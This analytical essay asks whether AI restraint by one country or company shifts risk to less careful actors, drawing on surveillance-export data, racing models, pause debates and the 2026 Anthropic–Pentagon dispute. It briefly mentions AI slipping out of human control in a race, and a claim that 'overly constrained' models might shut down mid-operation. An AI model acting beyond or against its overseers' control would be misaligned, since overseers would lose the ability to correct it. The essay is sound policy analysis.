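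San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, but only the federal government controls American exports. It has acted mainly against Chinese companies. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, on its export blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. American companies have since needed a licence to supply them with American technology. This can make the Chinese firms' products more expensive or less advanced, but it doesn't forbid them to sell to other countries. SIPRI notes a July 2024 proposal to add facial recognition itself to the American control list, which would affect sales by American companies.

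### Who buys from whom?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on this trade. It identifies 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. The four economists started from a Carnegie Endowment bibliography of 1,300 sources on governments' purchases of AI surveillance, only 313 of which described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies involved, and of the surveillance firms in a financial database. Software picked out the buyer, seller and year of each deal, and research assistants checked the results.

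The economists describe this as trade in facial recognition AI, but they also counted other products, such as security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge in China and Israeli software that Brazil's police used to trace drug money. The count also depends on what companies announce. American firms may keep quiet about sales to dictators, so the economists repeated their comparisons without the United States and got similar results.

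China made the most deals, 250 to the United States' 215, and sold to more countries. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies. Beraja and colleagues count a country as a mature democracy if it scores 7 or more on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
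| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All others | 14.2 | 5.5 |

These averages partly reflect wealth, since democracies tend to be richer and buy more of everything. The economists therefore controlled for each buyer's GDP and distance from the seller, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and lasers. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than this comparison would predict. The economists found no such pattern for the United States.

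Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance of a Chinese deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. This result is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is more believable because the economists found no such pattern for mature democracies, purchases from the United States or China's other advanced exports.

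Elections also became less fair in the weak democracies and autocracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Of 21 such countries that bought more than the median, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues think a government that wants more control may buy surveillance systems and rig elections at the same time, so they do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. They saw a similar but less certain decline in countries that bought American systems during unrest, so buying from a democracy does not guarantee harmless use.

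Earlier research by the same economists suggests that China leads because its police contracts gave companies money and large amounts of video to train their software on. The winners became more likely to export. A country that bans police use of surveillance AI may therefore weaken its exporters even without regulating exports, as Germany's nuclear exit weakened its reactor industry.

### Can a country ban a use and still sell the system?

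Selling a technology abroad after banning it at home can be consistent, depending on the reason for the ban. A city that gives up facial recognition because it catches too few criminals for the money can sell its old cameras without contradiction. The EU's stated reason is that some uses of AI violate fundamental rights. People in Baku have those rights too, so the same reason counts against selling the technology there. Italians avoided this kind of inconsistency in 1987, when they voted against nuclear power at home and also barred ENEL, the state electricity company, from building reactors abroad.

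Exporters reply that most surveillance products have lawful uses. The AI Act lets police scan a crowd for a kidnapped child, and a foreign police force may want the same system for the same purpose. This is a good argument against banning all exports of facial recognition, but a much weaker one for allowing exports of social scoring systems, which the EU does not allow for any purpose. European police also normally need advance approval to scan a crowd, and buying the software doesn't impose that requirement on foreign police. A government that accepted the exporters' argument could license sales only to countries where a judge can refuse police permission to use the system.

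A more practical objection is that export limits are hard to enforce. Once a foreign ministry has the software, the exporting country can't see how the ministry uses it, and a company can send updates over the internet without customs noticing. But Bulgaria, for example, can refuse a company an export licence without having inspectors in Azerbaijan. Enforcement is hardest for ordinary cameras and general image software, which millions of harmless customers buy. It is much easier for a complete system that a company builds and maintains for a foreign police force, because the company has to sign a contract, send staff and answer support calls for years.

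### Would a rival sell it anyway?

The reply that a rival would make the sale anyway holds only if leakage, the share of refused buyers who then buy from a rival, is close to 100%. If leakage were 70%, three in ten of the police forces that a country turned away would go without the technology, at least for a while.

Surveillance AI has many rival sellers. By the averages above, weak democracies and autocracies made about a quarter of their deals with China, a tenth with the United States, and the rest with sellers elsewhere. Repressive governments also buy from competing suppliers. Human Rights Watch reports that Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates each used spyware from both Gamma International and the Italian company Hacking Team, so each knew of another supplier if one refused. This is evidence that buyers could switch, but not of how many do so after a refusal.

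The closest thing to a test comes from American companies. Of the 23 in the study, three had announced limits on their sales. IBM refused to sell to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. Microsoft was first, in 2018. If these limits had led repressive governments to buy from China instead, China's tilt towards such buyers should have appeared only afterwards. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only deals made by the end of 2017. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means a tilt towards weak democracies and autocracies.

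| Seller | Deals up to 2017 | All deals, 2008–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| China | +17 | +22 |
| United States | −23 | −2 |

China's tilt existed before any American company limited its sales, so the economists conclude that American restraint does not explain it. More surprisingly, American sales shifted towards weak democracies and autocracies in the same years that three American companies were limiting theirs. Other American firms may have taken over the business, or the market may have grown in poorer countries. Either way, the United States as a whole did not withdraw, so the study can't show what buyers would do if it had.

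To test whether refusing a sale matters, researchers would need to follow particular buyers after a supplier turned them down. In one case from the nuclear trade, Germany delayed an export permit for electrical parts and Rosatom bought them from China. Buyers could probably replace standard cameras just as easily. A system would be harder to replace if a company had fitted it to the country's identity database and trained the police to use it. If the company then refused to maintain it, the buyer might lose a year or more.

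The argument that buyers will find another seller is strongest for a small country acting alone and weakens as more sellers refuse together. EU governments already share information about the exports they refuse, so that a company turned down in one country can't get the same deal approved in another. The Commission's worry about undercutting shows that it expects buyers to try other EU countries. China could still supply many of these buyers. But in "smart city" systems, which combine cameras and software to monitor whole cities, Germany made 124 deals to China's 158, so a joint refusal by European sellers would remove a large part of the supply, at least until Chinese firms expanded.

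Every exporter can argue that others will sell the equipment if it doesn't, and if all of them accept that argument, none will stop. An exporting country also has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on its rivals. Rwanda watches its critics abroad as well as at home, so if Poland licenses the export of interception equipment to Rwanda, it may endanger Rwandans living in Europe. They would be no safer if Rwanda bought the equipment elsewhere, but Poland would not have supplied it.

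## When does one country's restraint pass the risk to less careful actors?

Exporters who say that a rival would make the sale anyway often add that the rival would be less careful. If both claims are true, a country that stops can make the world more dangerous. The outcome depends on how much of the activity shifts to the rival (leakage) and how much more harm the rival causes each time. People who make this argument seldom estimate either.

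### The break-even leakage

Suppose a country ends 100 uses of an AI system, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. That prevents one expected accident. A rival with a 3% accident rate then takes up some of those uses. If it takes up 20 of them (20% leakage), it adds 0.6 expected accidents, so the total falls by 0.4. If it takes up 50 (50% leakage), it adds 1.5, so the total rises by 0.5.

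The same sum gives a general rule. If *h* is the country's own accident rate, *r* the rival's and *L* the leakage, ending 100 uses prevents 100*h* accidents and adds 100*Lr*. Restraint therefore lowers the total number of accidents only if *L* is less than *h*/*r*, which here is one third. The table keeps the country's own rate at 1% and varies the rival's.

| Rival's accident rate | Break-even leakage | Change in accidents at 20% leakage | Change in accidents at 50% leakage |
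|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None, always a gain | −0.9 | −0.75 |
| 1% | 100% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 50% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3% | 33% | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | +1.0 | +4.0 |

If the rival is equally careful, restraint lowers the total risk unless every use moves to the rival. If the rival is twice as dangerous, restraint raises the total risk only when more than half the uses move. The exporters' warning is most convincing when the rival is many times more dangerous, because restraint then raises the total risk even if only a small share of uses moves.

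A government may care more about its own citizens than about total harm. Suppose its own accidents harm only its own people, and a quarter of the harm from the rival's extra accidents crosses the border. At 50% leakage, the country avoids one accident's worth of harm and receives 0.375 from the rival's extra accidents, so its own risk falls by about 0.6, while people elsewhere bear 1.125 more. With these numbers, the country becomes safer at any leakage up to 100%, but the world becomes less safe when leakage exceeds one third.

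Giving up a high-risk AI use does less to protect a country's own citizens when the harm falls abroad. A country that exports surveillance systems does little harm to itself, so stopping cannot make its own citizens much safer, and it could make them slightly less safe if a rival's systems reach them. This is probably one reason governments ban surveillance at home more readily than they stop selling surveillance systems abroad.

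Break-even leakage is lower if the country replaces the AI system with something that also causes accidents. If the replacement's accident rate is 0.4%, ending 100 AI uses prevents only 0.6 accidents, and break-even leakage drops from 33% to 20%.

### The rival's other activity

The rival was probably using the technology before anyone else stopped, and another country's restraint can change how the rival uses it. Suppose the rival already had 400 uses, which caused 12 accidents. If its accidents rose or fell by about 8%, or about one accident, that would matter as much as everything the country gave up.

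A country that stops using a technology may lose its influence over the standards that others follow. If the rival's accident rate rose from 3% to 3.25% because nobody was pressing it to do better, its 400 existing uses would cause one more accident, which would cancel the benefit. But countries that give something up do not always lose influence. Canada and Norway suspended their own use of landmines and cluster munitions, respectively, and then led the negotiations to ban them.

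Knowledge can also pass to rivals when skilled people look for new jobs. After Austria gave up its Zwentendorf plant, some of its staff went to work at German reactors, which probably did no harm because Germany ran its reactors carefully. If a country gave up using AI to select targets, its specialists might find less careful employers. But rivals also learn from a country that keeps developing a technology, by reading its published research, copying its products and spying on it, so stopping could slow them down.

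The rival may also reduce its high-risk uses if it feels less threatened. Cutting its 400 uses by 5% would prevent 0.6 accidents. Past responses to restraint have been mixed. After the United States renounced biological weapons, Britain, Canada and Sweden declared that they would not make them, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

### A race in which caution loses

A rival may be careless because it is competing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster,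 and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team does. Enmity, *e*, is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins and 1 if losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Suppose three countries have capabilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.4, so it can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second country would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.4, giving it about a 40% chance of scoring 1. If it stays behind, it has an 80% chance of scoring 0.5. Its expected score is about 0.4 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful,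 the second country would overtake it.

The effect depends heavily on which country withdraws. If the third country withdraws, nothing changes. If the second withdraws, the leader is 0.5 ahead and can be completely safe. If the leader withdraws, the remaining two are only 0.1 apart, the new leader can maintain a safety level of just 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. The remaining two are less careful because they are so close together, not because they are more reckless by nature than the country that withdrew.

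Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. More surprisingly, they found that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other, because a team that can see it is just behind knows how much safety to give up to win. This is not evidence against inspections that verify a promise, since teams in the model cannot make promises.

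The model fits a race for a single decisive prize, such as superintelligence. It fits autonomous weapons less well, because armies buy them year after year and no one wins permanently. It doesn't fit police use of facial recognition, which involves no race.

### How long does a lead last?

Officials who oppose restraint usually assume that a lead is worth having. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that it rests on three assumptions:

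- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules often reduce uncertainty for companies, and that environmental standards helped to create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD.
- Racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. Abiri replies that it spreads tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and in the long run could produce AI that nobody can control.

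The reply that leads are short is the most useful here, though it supports arguments both for and against restraint. If capabilities spread within months, a country that holds back loses little. But its restraint also won't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long, because its rivals will soon have it.

Abiri's argument about cars is weaker when applied to weapons. Car makers had to meet a regulated market's standards to sell there, wherever they were based, but an army has no customers abroad who insist that its weapons be safe.

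Abiri defends safety rules, which can work even if no other country adopts them, and does not propose giving up high-risk AI uses. But some safety rules can also pass risk to less careful actors. A country can require DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer whose order fails the check may buy from a foreign company that doesn't screen.

### Pausing alone

Critics of a pause in AI development think that if only a few Western countries paused, much of the work would pass to less careful developers. They expect some laboratories to carry on illegally, training models on computers abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety to move to countries that had not paused, whose governments would welcome them. Chips would also keep improving during a pause. At the 2006 to 2021 rate, the same money would buy sixteen times the performance after ten years, so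 AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. Some critics add that a pause would also slow safety research, because researchers learn little without the newest models to study.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspected that people treat any pressure above zero as unlimited, so they dismiss a rule that cannot stop every dangerous project as worthless, even though it might stop many. This would amount to assuming 100% leakage without measuring it.

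Grace also listed valuable technologies that many countries have held back for safety or ethical reasons, often without a treaty. Hardly any country allows scientists to edit the genes of human babies, and China imprisoned the researcher who did it there. This is good evidence that restraint doesn't always pass the risk to less careful actors, but gene-edited babies would not have given China an advantage within a few years, as better weapons might. One of her examples also shows that caution can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

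Grace built a model in which a country can gain by being careful even if its rival races. In one version, an AI built without enough safety work has a 7% chance of destroying the world and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is slightly more likely to misuse its AI if it succeeds. A country that puts all its effort into safety gives up its 50% chance of coming first, but the rival can use half of that safety work. Grace found that complete caution was still the best choice, improving the expected result by about 4 points on a scale from 0 (the end of the world) to 100 (the best possible future). If the rival used none of the safety work, racing would do at least as well.

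Grace reached a different conclusion from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman mainly because safety work can spread between teams in her model, while in theirs each team's caution protects only its own AI. Grace admitted that her models are probably not very good, and small changes in their assumptions change the best choice. But they suggest that a cautious country can help on its own by publishing its safety research so that less careful rivals can use it.

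In the latest academic case against racing, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) want the United States to improve safety both by itself and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. They do not ask any country to stop alone. They argue that a racing country risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of the AI, and that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. If they are right about China, a country that races because it fears a reckless rival could push China into becoming one.

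The critics have a much stronger case against a pause in development than against giving up a particular use. Researchers might emigrate if they could no longer build advanced models at home, but they would have little reason to leave if the police stopped using live facial recognition or the army gave up one kind of targeting.

### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The refusal is a quick test of leakage between companies. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out both uses. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions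 but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He called this incompatible with democratic values, and Anthropic wanted to rule it out. He did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he said current AI was too unreliable to power them, so Anthropic wanted to postpone their use.

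Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*).

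OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms and claims that they include more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier contract.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
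| Enforcement | By contract only | By contract, and through OpenAI's own filters, its staff and a limit to cloud computers |

The limits on surveillance are similar. OpenAI added the clause on purchased data on 2 March, a few days after Amodei publicly raised that problem. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is looser than Anthropic's, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's limit might therefore allow a weapon that had passed the Pentagon's review. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they change later. That would be important now that Trump has ordered a revision, but the published text mentions the 2023 directive by date only in its sentence about testing.

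OpenAI's stronger argument is about enforcement. Anthropic could not technically block a forbidden use or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. OpenAI keeps its models off the computers inside weapons and says its own filters can detect a breach. This lowers the risk but does not remove it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that automated decision-making systems can also run in the cloud, although they are easier to cut off there.

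It is hard to say how much of the work Anthropic refused passed to other suppliers. The Pentagon found another supplier the same day, and Elon Musk's company xAI had also agreed to provide its models for classified work. But OpenAI would not say whether it was taking over Anthropic's tasks, and nobody outside the government knows whether any supplier's AI has been used for either of the purposes Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's spokesperson said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If this is true, there was no such work to pass on yet, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who should decide in future.

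### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting and that Hegseth had broken the law on supply chain risks. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

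Hegseth had also blacklisted Anthropic under another law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority considered it reasonable after Anthropic's refusal, and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

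### How a company differs from a country

If a company refuses to supply the Pentagon, another can step in, because the Pentagon still wants the technology. Nobody can step in that way for a government that gives up a use, because the government is itself the user. Anthropic's experience is therefore a better guide to what happens when a country stops selling something than when it stops using it. Even for sales, replacement is probably less likely than that experience suggests, because few buyers have as many willing suppliers as the Pentagon.

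A company can also suffer more than a country for refusing. The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic, which Kahn reports was expecting revenue of at least $18 billion in 2026, but the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. No higher authority can blacklist a country this way, although trading partners can threaten it, as American officials did when they linked tariff relief to the EU's digital rules. Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other companies agree, fewer will refuse.

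Some people think a company should not set such limits. AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. One of its lawyers, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but not that it may become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This objection has some force against Anthropic but none against a parliament that forbids its own army to use a weapon, because voters can replace the parliament.

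Anthropic's refusal may also have improved OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported the two limits, and many of his employees had signed a letter backing Amodei. OpenAI then asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Without the public dispute, OpenAI might have accepted "all lawful purposes" with fewer conditions, though this is a guess. Anthropic has probably lost influence in other ways, since the Pentagon planned a working group with the leading AI companies and a blacklisted company is less likely to have a say in it.

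### Are rivals always less careful?

Americans who warn about restraint often assume that Chinese developers are less careful. But even a single company can be more careful in some decisions than in others. For example, a developer might leave material about cyberattacks out of its training data, so that its new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If its previous model scored 30%, the filtering cancels a sixth of the improvement.

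If the developer then publishes the model, anyone can download it and train it further, perhaps on the material the developer left out. If the model stayed on the developer's own servers, the developer could monitor users and withdraw the model, but it can do neither after publication.

China's record of restraint varies with the technology, so a single accident rate for the whole country would hide these differences. China imprisoned the scientist who edited babies' genes, but it supports only a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons.

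### When the risk is likely to move

Restraint is more likely to pass the risk to less careful actors under these conditions:

- Another supplier is ready. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and Rosatom bought Chinese electrical parts when a German permit was late. Buyers of whole reactors take years to choose a supplier.
- Moving the activity costs less than obeying the rule. Multinational companies showed no measurable shift of emissions out of Europe while carbon was cheap, whereas Meta kept AI models out of Europe by changing a licence.
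- The new actor causes several times more harm per use. Nobody has shown this for OpenAI or for the design of Rosatom's reactors. China's sale of reactors to Pakistan, against the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is better evidence of a less careful seller.
- The country that stops was ahead, and those behind it are close together. The evidence for this is a mathematical model, and no historical case has tested it.
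- The rival can expand in secret while others hold back, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.
- The rival's harm crosses borders, as fallout from Chernobyl did and as attacks by autonomous weapons can. Wrongful arrests by foreign police mostly don't.
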